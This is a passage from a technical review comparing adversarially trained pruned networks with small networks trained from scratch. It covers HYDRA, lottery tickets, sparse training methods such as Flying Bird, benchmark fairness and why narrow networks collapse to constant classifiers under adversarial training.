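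HYDRA also restarts the learning rate at each stage. The rate starts at 0.1 for training the large network, 0.1 again for learning the importance scores, and 0.01 for fine-tuning. But on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, fine-tuning made one pruned network worse. Sehwag and colleagues suspected that the cause was the jump in the learning rate between the end of pruning and the start of fine-tuning.

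The 2019 VGG-16 experiments probably had the opposite problem. Sehwag and colleagues fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.001, which Wang, Qin and colleagues considered far too low in ordinary training. If that criticism also applies to adversarial training, the pruned networks could have done better than reported.

Those 200 extra epochs may still have helped. With structured pruning at a ratio of 75%, the network ended up 4.3 points more robust than the unpruned one, but the same schedule with unstructured pruning left VGG-16 at 39.8% to 41.4%, below the original 43.3%. Fine-tuning the unpruned network for 200 epochs as well would show whether the extra training helped. For a fair comparison between the routes, the scratch network would also need the same sequence of learning rates as the pruned one, including restarts. Neither group included either control in its 2019 experiments.

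### Choosing which epoch to report

Ye and colleagues knew that critics might call their CIFAR-10 baselines weak, and they list four precautions. They started with a high learning rate of 0.1, as Liu and colleagues had recommended. They trained for 300 epochs, dividing the rate by ten at epochs 80 and 150. They doubled the training time if the loss was still falling. They reported each network's accuracy at the point where its average loss on clean and adversarial test images was lowest.

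The first three make the scratch networks stronger. The fourth uses the test images to choose the result, which makes the reported accuracy slightly too high. Suppose a network's true robust accuracy has levelled off, and the measured figure varies randomly from epoch to epoch with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best of 10 independent measurements will be about 0.46 points too high on average, and the best of 100 about 0.75 points. The larger error would be enough to create the two smallest ResNet gains, which were both 0.72 points.

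The true bias is probably smaller, since neighbouring epochs resemble each other and the rule selects the lowest loss, not the highest accuracy. The bias also largely cancels out if the same rule is used for both routes over the same number of epochs. Ye and colleagues list the rule among the precautions for their baselines but do not say whether they applied it to the pruned networks. If they didn't, the rule favoured training from scratch, and pruning's real advantage was a little larger than reported.

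Which epoch a group reports matters more when training is long. Ye and colleagues note that adversarial training overfits more than ordinary training, so a network may do worse on test images at epoch 600 than at epoch 200. A group that reports the last epoch would then conclude that the extra training was harmful, while a group that reports the best epoch would not. Anyone who gives a network trained from scratch hundreds of additional epochs therefore needs a sound way to choose when to stop.

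The usual solution is to set aside some training images and use them to choose settings. For HYDRA, Sehwag and colleagues held out 10% of the training set during tuning, then trained on the full set for the final results.

### What counts as the same size

Two dense networks of the same shape need the same resources and run at the same speed on a given device. Sparse networks are harder to compare, because a network with fewer weights does not necessarily do less arithmetic, use less memory or run faster.

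The amount of arithmetic depends on where the remaining weights are. A convolutional layer applies each weight at every position of its output map, and the maps are smaller in later layers. In a typical VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, the second layer has 36,864 weights and a map of 32 × 32 positions, so it needs about 37.7 million multiplications per image. One of the last layers has 64 times as many weights (2,359,296) but a map of only 2 × 2, so it needs a quarter as many multiplications, about 9.4 million. A pruning method that removes weights mostly from the last layers can therefore reach a very high pruning ratio while saving a much smaller share of the computation. HYDRA avoids this by pruning every layer in the same proportion.

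A sparse network also has to store the position of each remaining weight. The VGG-16 used for HYDRA has 15.3 million weights, which take 61.2 MB at 32 bits each. The next table shows how much memory the pruned network needs under two simple storage schemes. The first stores a 32-bit position with every remaining weight, and the second stores one bit for every original weight to mark whether it remains.

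| Weights removed | Remaining weights alone | With 32-bit positions | With a one-bit mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.1 MB | 12.2 MB | 8.0 MB |
| 99% | 0.6 MB | 1.2 MB | 2.5 MB |

With the better scheme in each row, the "tenfold" compression is about 7.6-fold and the "hundredfold" compression is fiftyfold. A small dense network doesn't have to store positions, so for equal memory it could have about 13% of the original weights in the first case and 2% in the second. Comparing a sparse network with a dense one that has the same number of weights therefore favours the sparse one. The effect grows if the weights use fewer bits. Sehwag and colleagues reduced the weights of their 99% pruned VGG-16 to 8 bits with almost no loss of accuracy, and 32-bit positions would then take four times as much memory as the weights.

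Speed differs even more. Piras and colleagues describe the speed-up from unstructured pruning as limited on regular hardware, so a wide sparse network with 1% of its weights may run hardly any faster there than the original. A dense network with 1% of the weights runs faster on any device. Ye and colleagues and the 2019 study by Sehwag and colleagues give width factors and pruning ratios, but no running times.

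### The strength of the attack

Both groups tested their CIFAR-10 networks with ten-step PGD, the same attack they had trained against. PGD uses a fixed step size and loss function, and it can miss an adversarial example that a different attack would find. AutoAttack runs four attacks, including a version of PGD that adjusts its step size and an attack that doesn't use gradients. It counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail.

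AutoAttack would change the comparison if it lowered the robust accuracy of some networks much more than that of others, but the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

Sehwag and colleagues found that stronger attacks lowered robust accuracy by nearly the same amount in pruned and unpruned networks. Their unpruned VGG-16 fell 3.6 points, from 51.9% under 50-step PGD to 48.3% under AutoAttack. With 95% of its weights removed, the network fell 3.9 points, from 48.7% to 44.8% (their text gives 3.7 points). Running PGD with 100 random restarts also lowered the two networks' accuracy by about the same amount, 0.7 and 0.6 points.

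Figures collected by Piras and colleagues are less reassuring. They compared PGD results from the original papers with their own AutoAttack results for the same methods, and the difference ranged from 1.70 to 6.37 points. Such uneven corrections can change the order. Two methods, TwinRep and RobustBird, had similar PGD scores for a ResNet-18 with 95% of its weights removed:

| Method | PGD, original paper | AutoAttack, Piras and colleagues |
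|---|---|---|
| RobustBird | 47.53 | 44.60 |
| TwinRep | 47.10 | 41.47 |

A gap of 0.4 points became one of 3.1. With 90% removed, TwinRep was slightly ahead under PGD and slightly behind under AutoAttack.

The attack may not explain the whole difference, however, because Piras and colleagues attacked networks they had trained themselves with the methods' code. Their full-size ResNet-18, trained with the code of Ye and colleagues, had a clean accuracy of 79.06%, while the original paper reported 82.71%. Clean accuracy involves no attack, so the networks themselves must have differed. Some of the supposed overestimate in PGD scores may therefore come from weaker training in the benchmark. But some of the figures make the overestimate look smaller than it is, because they compare an original network with 93.75% of its weights removed to a new one with only 90% removed.

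### What the Piras benchmark standardized

Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 methods for pruning robust networks and found that only 9 had been tested with AutoAttack, though some of the methods predate it. Their benchmark uses two architectures, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, and two main datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Structured methods must reach 50%, 75% and 90% sparsity, and unstructured methods 90%, 95% and 99%. The benchmark then runs AutoAttack on the entire test set with a budget of 8/255.

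The benchmark also removes an unfair advantage in data by training HYDRA on the standard CIFAR-10 dataset. HYDRA's original results used 500,000 additional images with machine-generated labels. Reproduction was still imperfect, with CIFAR-10 results differing from the published ones by about 15 points for one method and about 5 for another.

Training is not standardized in the same way. Each method keeps its own recipe, and before pruning, the full-size ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 ranged from 43.50% to 49.48% accuracy under AutoAttack. A method that starts from a better network has an advantage unrelated to pruning. HARP and PwoA did start from the same network, which had 49.48% accuracy. After structured pruning at 90%, HARP had 41.59% and PwoA had 28.56%, so the difference between them came from pruning and fine-tuning.

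Most papers had left out a simple baseline, which is to prune the smallest weights. Removing them in equal proportion from every layer gave a ResNet-18 with 30.04% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity. When Piras and colleagues set a different proportion for each layer using LAMP, a rule that takes little compute, the same method reached 36.98%, higher than five of the ten specialized unstructured methods. If a small improvement can raise a simple pruning baseline by almost seven points, a simple baseline for training a small network from scratch might also have room to improve.

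The ranking also depends on the perturbation budget. The benchmark includes an attack that finds the smallest successful perturbation for each image, which shows how accuracy falls as the budget grows. Among three leading unstructured methods, HARP was the most robust at small budgets, FlyingBird typically at budgets close to 8/255, and HYDRA at larger ones. A network trained from scratch that loses to a pruned one at 8/255 could in principle win at another budget, but almost all the original comparisons tested only one budget.

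The benchmark's published tables don't include a small dense network, but adding one would be straightforward because the datasets, architectures and attack are already fixed. A narrowed ResNet-18 could be compared with the four structured pruning methods at 50% sparsity, which scored between 42.68% and 45.58% on CIFAR-10. Its layer widths would have to be taken from the pruned networks, because Piras and colleagues define sparsity as a share of "parameters" and use that word for both weights and filters.

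## What must the small network inherit from the large one?

A network made by unstructured pruning inherits two things from the large network: a mask, which fixes where its weights are, and the trained values of those weights. Either could explain why it beats a network trained from scratch. To separate their effects, researchers have built small networks that keep only some of what a pruned network inherits.

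| Small network | Where the mask comes from | Starting values of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights kept | the large network, after training | their values after that training |
| Lottery ticket | the large network, after training | their values before that training |
| Mask only | the large network, after training | new random values |
| Nothing kept | chance, or a rule that needs no trained network | random values |

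If the trained values are essential, only the network in the first row should do well. If only the wiring matters, the first three should do about equally well. If a network that inherits nothing from the large one does just as well, training the large one was unnecessary.

### Keeping the trained weights

HYDRA, the method of Sehwag and colleagues from 2020, keeps both the mask and the trained weights. It adjusts the importance scores s while the trained weights θ stay fixed, and the mask m(s) keeps the weights with the largest scores in each layer, ignoring their sign. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) gives the objective in this form:

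$$\min_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(m(s)\odot\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y\big)\right]$$

This is the adversarial training objective, optimized over s instead of θ. After each attack the algorithm updates every score, including those of weights outside the current mask, so a removed weight can return. Suppose a layer can keep two of three weights, and their scores are 0.10, 0.06 and 0.05, so the third is removed. If bringing it back would lower the adversarial loss, its score rises, and at 0.07 it replaces the second.

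HYDRA's starting scores are proportional to the trained weights:

$$s_i^{(0)} = \sqrt{\frac{6}{n}}\;\frac{\theta_i}{\max|\theta|}$$

Here n is the number of inputs to each filter, and the maximum is over the weights in the layer. With 64 input channels and 3 × 3 filters, n is 576 and the square root is about 0.10, so the largest weight starts with a score of 0.10 and a weight half as large starts with 0.05. The first mask therefore removes the smallest weights. Training the scores improves on this mask, and the final masks drop some large weights and keep some smaller ones. Five epochs were enough for a large gain, but the scores needed about 5,000 training images before they clearly improved on removing the smallest weights.

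The next table gives the results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The unpruned network scored 82.7/51.9. All the networks except those in the "from scratch" column inherited trained weights.

| Weights removed | From scratch | Random starting scores (four versions) | Smallest weights removed | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74.7/45.6 | 74.8–75.3 / 44.8–45.2 | 78.8/47.7 | 80.5/49.5 |
| 95% | 71.5/42.3 | 72.4–73.3 / 42.1–42.5 | 76.7/45.2 | 78.9/48.7 |
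| 99% | 34.4/24.6 | 65.4–66.3 / 36.4–36.8 | 63.2/34.1 | 73.2/41.7 |

HYDRA's lead over training from scratch grows from 3.9 points of robust accuracy to 6.4 and then 17.1. At 90% and 95%, the lead depends on the mask, since networks with random starting scores did only about as well as those trained from scratch. Their scores went through the same training, but the gradients were much smaller from a random start, and the search ended with a worse mask.

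At 99% pruning, the trained values clearly help. Sehwag and colleagues also measured a 99% pruned VGG-16 before fine-tuning, when every remaining weight still had its value from the large network. It scored 66.8/35.8, compared with 34.4/24.6 for the network trained from scratch. Fine-tuning then added about six points to each figure.

A good mask can produce robustness even from weights that never went through adversarial training. An ordinary VGG-16 had 95.0% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. After the score search removed half of its weights, it reached 43.5% robust accuracy without fine-tuning. The same search in an adversarially trained VGG-16 reached 51.4%. Choosing which half of 15.3 million weights to keep so that the network resists an attack is a kind of adversarial training, so this result does not mean that the robustness was already there. The pruned network also still has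 half its weights, so it is not very compact.

The mask matters more as the network gets smaller. Starting from the same trained VGG-16, this time without extra training images, HYDRA beat ADMM pruning by 0.7 points of robust accuracy at 90% pruning, 1.1 at 95% and 3.8 at 99%. On MobileNet-v2, which is already compact, ADMM pruning at 99% produced a classifier that gives every image the same label, while HYDRA reached 39.7/26.4. Filter pruning remains hard even with learned scores. Removing half of VGG-16's filters cut robust accuracy from 51% to 38.0% with HYDRA and to 34.7% with the smallest-weight rule. HARP, a later method, also learns how much to remove from each layer.

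### What HYDRA's scratch baseline was

Pruning leads the scratch column by 17 points at 99%, but that column most likely describes wide sparse networks, rather than the narrow dense ones an engineer would probably build. The lead is therefore not direct evidence that pruning beats training a narrow dense network. Sehwag and colleagues ask in their main text why one should not simply train a compact network from scratch, and they refer to an appendix for the details. The networks in that appendix were sparse from the start, with a set share of their weights missing.

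In the appendix, a small seven-layer network with 75% of its weights missing kept 92% of its clean accuracy under ordinary training, but only 74% of its robust accuracy under adversarial training with a budget of 8/255. The paper does not specify how the missing weights were chosen. If they were chosen at random, this baseline belongs in the last row of the first table, since it inherited neither a mask nor weights from the large network.

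The random weights may also have started at the wrong scale, a problem that Wang, Qin and colleagues pointed out in wide networks with zeroed filters. If the weights are scaled for a full layer but 99% of the inputs have been removed, each filter's output starts at about a tenth of the intended size. Normalization layers correct much of this, and Sehwag and colleagues may have rescaled the weights, but the wrong initial scale could still explain some of the drop to 24.6%.

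### Keeping only the original starting values

Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis in 2019. It holds that a large network with random weights contains a sparse part that could have trained to the same accuracy by itself. To find this "winning ticket", one trains the large network, removes the smallest weights and resets the others to their initial values, which erases everything they learned. When trained, a winning ticket should match the large network. It should also beat the same sparse network trained from new random weights, since otherwise its original starting values don't matter.

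Ye and colleagues tested the idea with LeNet on MNIST by adversarially training narrow networks that took their starting values from wider ones. In the abstract they conclude that a small network cannot become both accurate and robust this way, but in the discussion of the results they say only that the hypothesis needs more careful study in the adversarial setting. Their figures can be compared with their own results for training from scratch and for ADMM pruning. "Constant" marks a network that predicts the same class for every input.

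| Width factor, start → final | From scratch | Original starting values | ADMM pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 → 8 | 98.85/93.51 | 98.96/95.49 | 99.01/95.44 |
| 16 → 4 | 98.15/91.38 | 98.42/91.63 | 98.87/94.77 |
| 8 → 4 | 98.15/91.38 | 98.64/94.66 | 98.87/94.27 |
| 16 → 2 | constant | constant | 98.07/89.95 |
| 8 → 2 | constant | 97.36/90.19 | 98.31/93.93 |
| 4 → 2 | constant | constant | 97.68/91.77 |
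| 16 → 1 | constant | constant | 96.19/87.79 |
| 8 → 1 | constant | constant | 97.31/92.16 |
| 4 → 1 | constant | constant | 96.22/89.41 |
| 2 → 1 | constant | constant | constant |

The example Ye and colleagues discuss is 4 → 2, where the hypothesis fails completely. But two of the larger networks, those in the 16 → 8 and 8 → 4 rows, matched pruning. They were also about a point more robust than the full-size networks that supplied their starting values (94.65% at width factor 16 and 93.51% at width factor 8), so they are winning tickets by the hypothesis's own standard.

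At width factor 1 the inherited starting values never helped, and at width factor 2 they helped in one of three cases. Pruning worked in all of those cases except 2 → 1. So on MNIST, good starting values could replace trained weights in a medium-sized network but not in a very small one. Each cell is a single result, and the gap between 94.66% from 8 → 4 and 91.63% from 16 → 4 suggests that a lot depends on which starting values the small network gets.

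Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training*, attribute the failures to the size of the network. They removed 80% of the weights from a LeNet with two convolutional layers and got a constant classifier on MNIST, as Ye and colleagues had. With VGG-16, the ticket trained successfully. Wang, Liao and colleagues instead blame the practice of shrinking every layer by the same ratio, which can leave the smallest layers too small. Size could explain the failures at width factor 1, but it explains those at width factor 2 less well, because the same small network reached 97.36/90.19 from one set of starting values and failed from two others.

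### Lottery tickets on CIFAR-10

Both groups found tickets that worked on CIFAR-10. Li, Wang and colleagues trained a VGG-16 for 100 epochs against a weak one-step attack, removed the smallest 80% of its weights, reset the rest and retrained with ten-step PGD. The ticket roughly matched the full network in fewer epochs. It scored 76.48/45.73 after 60 epochs and 78.07/44.53 after 100, while the full network scored 77.21/44.78 after 100.

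They repeated this with a much larger network, WideResNet-34-10. After 40 epochs, the ticket reached 87.72% clean accuracy and 50.37% under 20-step PGD, compared with 86.21% and 50.07% for the full network. Finding and training the ticket took about half as long as training the full network. The result is weak evidence about small networks, though, because the ticket keeps a fifth of the full network's 46 million weights. That is more than nine million, not far short of a whole ResNet-18.

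Wang, Liao and colleagues pruned further, to 95%. They ranked weights across the whole network, removed a batch, reset the rest, and repeated this up to four times. They trained adversarially for only one epoch before each cut, so finding the mask for a 90% ticket took three epochs. They also pruned the same architectures once, after full training, and kept the trained weights. The next table compares the two methods.

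| Network | Weights removed | Original starting values | Trained weights | Ticket's lead in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 30% | 84.29/45.54 | 81.92/46.56 | −1.02 |
| ResNet-18 | 60% | 84.03/47.99 | 84.73/49.64 | −1.65 |
| ResNet-18 | 90% | 70.29/47.36 | 83.89/47.09 | +0.27 |
| VGG-16 | 30% | 80.90/45.58 | 80.43/44.24 | +1.34 |
| VGG-16 | 60% | 80.05/45.56 | 80.26/43.51 | +2.05 |
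| VGG-16 | 90% | 78.87/45.15 | 79.83/44.36 | +0.79 |

The tickets were more robust in four of the six rows, and by 0.3 points on average across all six. The trained values gave no consistent advantage up to 90% sparsity, which is surprising because they come from a full run of adversarial training. However, the masks also differ between the columns, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting values. The clean accuracy of 70.29% for the ResNet-18 ticket at 90% is also suspicious, because the paper lists the same figure at 95%.

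At 95%, the tickets' robust accuracy fell to 39.35% on ResNet-18 and 40.10% on VGG-16. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, 90% tickets still matched the full networks, with 21.27% against 21.13% for ResNet-18 and 18.89% against 18.86% for VGG-16.

Other work on tickets is divided. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review, cites one study in which fine-tuning the trained weights gave more robustness than the winning ticket did. *Finding Dynamics Preserving Adversarial Winning Tickets* (2022) looks for a mask under which the sparse network trains in nearly the same way as the dense one. As the mask keeps more weights, the sparse network's accuracy curves during training converge to the dense network's.

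### Keeping only the mask

To test whether the mask is enough, one can keep it and draw new random weights. Wang, Liao and colleagues did this for two unstructured rules, one that removes the same share of weights from each layer and one that ranks weights across the whole network. With 60% of the weights removed, they reported these results on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Rule for removing weights | Trained weights | New random weights | Lead of trained weights in robust accuracy |
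|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | same share per layer | 82.21/48.44 | 82.58/46.40 | +2.04 |
| VGG-16 | same share per layer | 78.78/43.30 | 78.26/43.79 | −0.49 |
| VGG-16 | ranked across the network | 80.26/43.51 | 80.23/45.22 | −1.71 |

Wang, Liao and colleagues found little or no benefit from inherited weights with plain filter pruning, but they conclude that inherited weights almost always do better than random ones when the pruning method also determines the layout. On VGG-16 at 60%, however, random weights gave higher robust accuracy under both rules, at nearly the same clean accuracy. The network with random weights in the last row was only 0.34 points behind the VGG-16 lottery ticket at the same pruning ratio, so the ticket's original starting values can't have added much there.

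Li, Wang and colleagues found that starting values did matter. At 80% pruning, their tickets learned faster than the same masks with new random weights and finished with higher clean and robust accuracy. The advantage could come partly from faster learning, in which case training the random version for longer would reduce it. The two results also come from different networks and pruning ratios, and neither group reports how much its figures vary between runs.

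The mask can come from a network that is not robust. Li, Wang and colleagues trained a VGG-16 against a one-step attack, and it had 89% accuracy under that attack but only 0.4% under 20-step PGD. Yet after PGD training, tickets from it were almost exactly as robust as tickets from a network trained with PGD throughout. Li, Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that a ticket does not work by passing on what the large network learned, since the large network had no useful robustness.

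Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Sparsity Winning Twice*, found a way to obtain the mask with even less computation. Their method, Robust Bird, trains the large network normally and checks after every epoch which weights are smallest. Once the mask has almost stopped changing, usually early in training, the method fixes it and trains the sparse network adversarially. On CIFAR-100 with 90% and 95% of the weights removed, masks from normal training led to robust accuracy up to 1.27 points higher than masks from adversarial training.

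HYDRA seems to contradict this, because its advantage came from choosing the mask under attack. The reason may be that HYDRA keeps the trained weights, so its mask has to suit those values. A ticket or a re-initialized network relearns its weights under adversarial training and can adapt them to whatever mask it has.

### Training a sparse network without a dense stage

The remaining possibility is to do without a trained large network. Özdenizci and Legenstein proposed one such method, Bayesian Sparse Robust Training (BSR-Net), in 2021. It starts adversarial training with a sparse network and changes the connections during training, so the network learns its connections and weights together. According to *Balance is Essence* (2023), the method removes all negative weights at each change of the mask and adds new weights at random positions.

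Chen and colleagues tested a similar method, Flying Bird, against many alternatives. Flying Bird starts with a random mask. After every 2,000 updates, it removes the smallest weights and adds the same number where the gradient is largest, because new connections there should reduce the loss fastest. The new weights start at zero. The share of weights replaced starts at 50% and falls gradually. With 45,000 training images in batches of 128, a run of 200 epochs includes about 35 rounds of replacement.

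The sparse network has a fixed number of weights at any one time, but rewiring can test many more over the whole run. Sparse-training researchers call this in-time over-parameterization. If a large network helps because it offers a wide choice of connections, rewiring provides some of that choice without training them all at once.

The experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and PGD attacks of 10 steps in training and 20 in testing. Chen and colleagues trained each final network adversarially for 200 epochs and chose the best epoch using held-out training images. The unpruned network scored 81.15/51.10. The last column gives the computation per image as a share of the unpruned network's.

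| Network | 80% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed | Arithmetic at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense network with equally many weights | 76.64/49.04 | 77.13/46.81 | 3% |
| Random mask | 77.75/49.32 | 75.25/47.09 | 10% |
| Random mask, share per layer set by a formula | 79.73/51.12 | 81.06/49.74 | 18% |
| Mask chosen before training (SynFlow) | 79.08/51.17 | 81.15/50.08 | 20% |
| Mask from early ordinary training (Robust Bird) | 78.46/50.18 | 77.96/49.09 | 15% |
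| Mask from a fully trained dense network | 79.80/50.16 | 77.99/49.31 | 14% |
| Wiring changed during training (Flying Bird) | 80.55/51.62 | 79.62/50.97 | 18% |

The small dense network and the network with a plain random mask were the least robust at both ratios, with robustness within 0.3 points of each other. Extra width therefore gained almost nothing without a sensible choice of weights. HYDRA's scratch results at 90% might also have been similar with a narrow dense network, although VGG-16 could behave differently and these experiments only tested ratios well below 99%.

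The formula in the third row, called Ideal Gas Quotas, sets how many weights each layer keeps, and the weights are then chosen at random. The resulting mask gained 1.8 points of robust accuracy over the plain random mask at 80% and 2.65 points at 90%. It also beat the mask from a fully trained dense network, by 0.96 and 0.43 points, with about a sixth of the training computation at 90%. At these ratios, the small network therefore did not need to inherit anything the large one had learned.

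This weakens part of the case for HYDRA's inheritance. Sehwag and colleagues compared HYDRA with a single scratch network at each pruning ratio, and HYDRA led by 3.9 points at 90%. If the scratch network had a random mask that kept the same share of weights in every layer, choosing better shares for each layer might alone have closed much of that gap. There is no similar reason to dismiss HYDRA's 17-point lead at 99%.

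Flying Bird improved on the formula by another 0.50 points at 80% and 1.23 points at 90%. Both networks had the same layer shares and needed the same amount of arithmetic, so the gain came from changing the connections. At 80%, Flying Bird stayed within about half a point of the unpruned network's robust accuracy in all five combinations of network and dataset, including ones with VGG-16, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). In the later AutoAttack benchmark by Piras and colleagues, the three leading unstructured methods were Flying Bird, HARP and HYDRA. HARP and HYDRA both start from a trained dense network.

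At 90% sparsity, Flying Bird was 4.16 points more robust than the small dense network with the same number of weights, but the comparison is not quite fair because Flying Bird needed almost six times as much arithmetic per image. Flying Bird+, which also adjusts the number of weights during training, allows a closer match. Starting from 90% sparsity, it scored 79.95/50.88 and used slightly less arithmetic in both training and use than the small dense network in the 80% column, which scored 76.64/49.04. This reduces the sparse network's lead in robust accuracy to 1.84 points, and an engineer would get that advantage only on hardware that can skip the missing weights.

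The evidence so far does not suggest that a small dense network benefits from shrinking some layers more than others. Wang, Liao and colleagues trained a dense VGG-16 from random weights, using the layer widths that network slimming had chosen at a 60% ratio, and it reached 43.74% robust accuracy. With all layers shrunk equally at the same ratio, it reached 44.21%.

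## Is the small network too small, or only hard to train?

When adversarial training turns a small network into a constant classifier, either no weights would make a network of that shape robust, or such weights exist and training fails to find them. Pruning can settle the question because it produces weights for the small network. If even one pruned network of that shape is robust, the shape is large enough and the problem lies in training.

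The clearest test is the LeNet at width factor 1 on MNIST, which has a little over 13,000 weights and the same layer sizes as the smallest network in the capacity experiments of Mądry and colleagues. Ye and colleagues found that ordinary training gave this network 98.25% clean accuracy but no robustness. Adversarial training from scratch gave it 11.35% accuracy on both clean and adversarial images. Pruning a network at width factor 8 down to the same size gave 97.31% clean accuracy and 92.16% adversarial accuracy.

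So the small LeNet is large enough for strong robustness, as the pruned networks of Ye and colleagues show, although they write that a network of this size lacks the capacity for it. The same pruned network also held up under other attacks, scoring 92.33% under C&W and at least 93.47% against adversarial examples made on larger networks. LeNet has no shortcut connections, so the pruned network should have exactly the same shape as the one that failed.

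This argument shows that good weights exist, but not that training could reach them from a random start.

### Why training settles on one answer

A network that scores 11.35% on MNIST predicts "1" for every image. No attack can change that prediction, so the network's clean and robust accuracy are identical.

The training loss explains why a network might learn to ignore the image. For one image, the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct digit. A network that ignores the image and gives every digit a probability of 0.1 has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, whatever the attacker does.

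Suppose that early in training the network learns a feature that raises the correct digit's score to 1 point above the other nine. On clean images the loss falls from 2.30 to 1.46. But if the attacker can reverse the feature, so that the correct digit scores 1 point below the others, the loss rises to 3.24. Halving the feature's weight reduces this to 2.76, and removing the feature brings it back to 2.30. Adversarial training uses only the attacked images, so it removes the feature, even though ordinary training would have kept and developed it.

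The network can then only adjust the single set of probabilities it gives for every image. This barely lowers the loss because the digits are almost equally common in MNIST. The best fixed set gives slightly more probability to 1, the most common digit.

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, measured the loss at ten random settings of the weights. On MNIST the average was 2.3029 without an attack and 2.3429 under an attack with a budget of 0.3. The loss under attack is about 0.04 above ln 10, the loss of a network that ignores its input and gives all ten classes equal probability. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the average was 2.3071, only about 0.005 above ln 10. Training may therefore be less likely to settle on a constant answer on CIFAR-10. That would fit the experiments of Ye and colleagues, in which training from scratch failed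 at width factors 1 and 2 on MNIST but only for the smallest LeNet on CIFAR-10.

For linear classifiers, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues proved that a constant answer becomes the best possible one when the budget is large enough. One of their illustrations shows how this happens. It has a single input x = 1, a single weight θ and the loss ln(1 + e^(θx)), so training should make θ negative. The attacker can move x anywhere between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. It picks the largest value if θ is positive and the smallest if θ is negative. At θ = 0, the slope of the loss is therefore different on each side:

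$$\text{left: } \frac{1-\varepsilon}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{right: } \frac{1+\varepsilon}{2}$$

With ε = 0.6, the slopes of the loss to the left and right of θ = 0 are 0.2 and 0.8. Both are positive, so gradient descent moves θ below zero and the classifier learns. With ε = 1.2, the slopes are −0.1 and 1.1, so the loss rises in both directions and training stays at θ = 0. The attacker can now change the sign of the input, so the classifier can learn nothing from it.

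The proof does not extend to deep networks. The small LeNet can do better than give every image the same label, since a pruned network of the same shape classifies 92% of attacked images correctly.

### Trials with other starting weights

Ye and colleagues tested whether better random initialization would help. They adversarially trained the LeNet at width factor 1 for 300 epochs with seven ways of drawing the starting weights and three optimizer settings (Adam, SGD and a cosine learning-rate schedule). They ran each of the 21 combinations with ten random seeds and reported the average accuracy.

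Nineteen combinations scored exactly 11.35/11.35, so presumably every run in them failed. The other two used Adam. One drew its initial weights from a uniform distribution and averaged 78.86/70.47. The other used "Kaiming normal" weights, which are scaled to the number of inputs in each layer, and averaged 19.68/19.02, with one run in ten succeeding.

Ye and colleagues conclude that such a small network is extremely difficult to train from scratch and that even the exceptions were much worse than the pruned networks, but they compare averages that include failed runs. If nine of the Kaiming runs scored 11.35%, the tenth must have reached about 94.7/88.1. That would be slightly more robust than the network pruned from width factor 16 (96.19/87.79), though still four points behind the best pruned one.

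The uniform result is more surprising. Seven perfect runs and three failures would average only 73.4% clean accuracy, so at least eight of the ten runs must have learned to do more than give a constant answer. The paper's wording leaves some doubt about whether the reported accuracy is an average of ten runs. If it comes from a single run, that run was far less robust than the pruned networks. Either way, a small network can sometimes become robust when trained from random weights, without starting from a large network.

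The lottery ticket experiment also suggests that the network at width factor 2 is hard to train rather than too small, because one set of inherited starting values worked where new random weights had failed.

Ye and colleagues interpret the 11.35% result as a saddle point, a place where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. (Mądry and colleagues also use the term "saddle point problem", but for the whole min-max objective.) They suggest that large networks converge well because they have more parameters than they need, while small ones get stuck. Their evidence is that the training loss stays flat in most runs and falls in the successful one. They don't report the curvature measurements needed to tell a saddle point from a region that is flat in every direction.

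### Dead layers and unstable gradients

A flat region could easily form in a very narrow network. Most of these networks use the ReLU function, which outputs zero whenever its input is negative. A neuron is dead if it outputs zero for every training image. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues point out that adversarial training favours dead neurons because a perturbation cannot affect them.

If every neuron in a layer dies, the layers before it receive no gradient, and the layers after it receive the same input for every image. The network then predicts the same class for every image, and extra epochs will not help. By contrast, the randomness of training might eventually move the weights away from a saddle point.

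Width gives a layer some protection against dying. If each filter had an independent 50% chance of dying, a layer with 2 filters, like the first layer of the smallest LeNet, would die in a quarter of runs. A layer with 32 filters, as at width factor 16, would die about once in four billion runs. Real filters do not die independently, but Liu, Salzmann and colleagues found that dead layers usually occur in narrow networks with a large budget.

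They also measured how the budget affects training in networks that do learn. In the first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10, a larger budget made the gradients smaller, and the weights moved away from their starting values more slowly. In the last 2,000 updates, gradients nearly vanished in ordinary training but remained large in adversarial training, and were larger with a larger budget, so the weights kept moving instead of settling.

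The cause of this late instability is that a tiny change in the weights can change the attacker's best perturbation completely. In the one-weight example, the attacker switches from one end of its range to the other as θ passes zero, and the slope jumps by ε. For smooth networks, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues prove a general version:

$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \le L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}$$

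Here L_ε is the adversarial loss, L_θθ limits how fast the gradient changes with the weights, and L_θx limits how fast it changes with the input. In ordinary training ε is zero, so two nearly equal sets of weights have nearly equal gradients. In adversarial training, the last term remains no matter how close the two sets of weights are.

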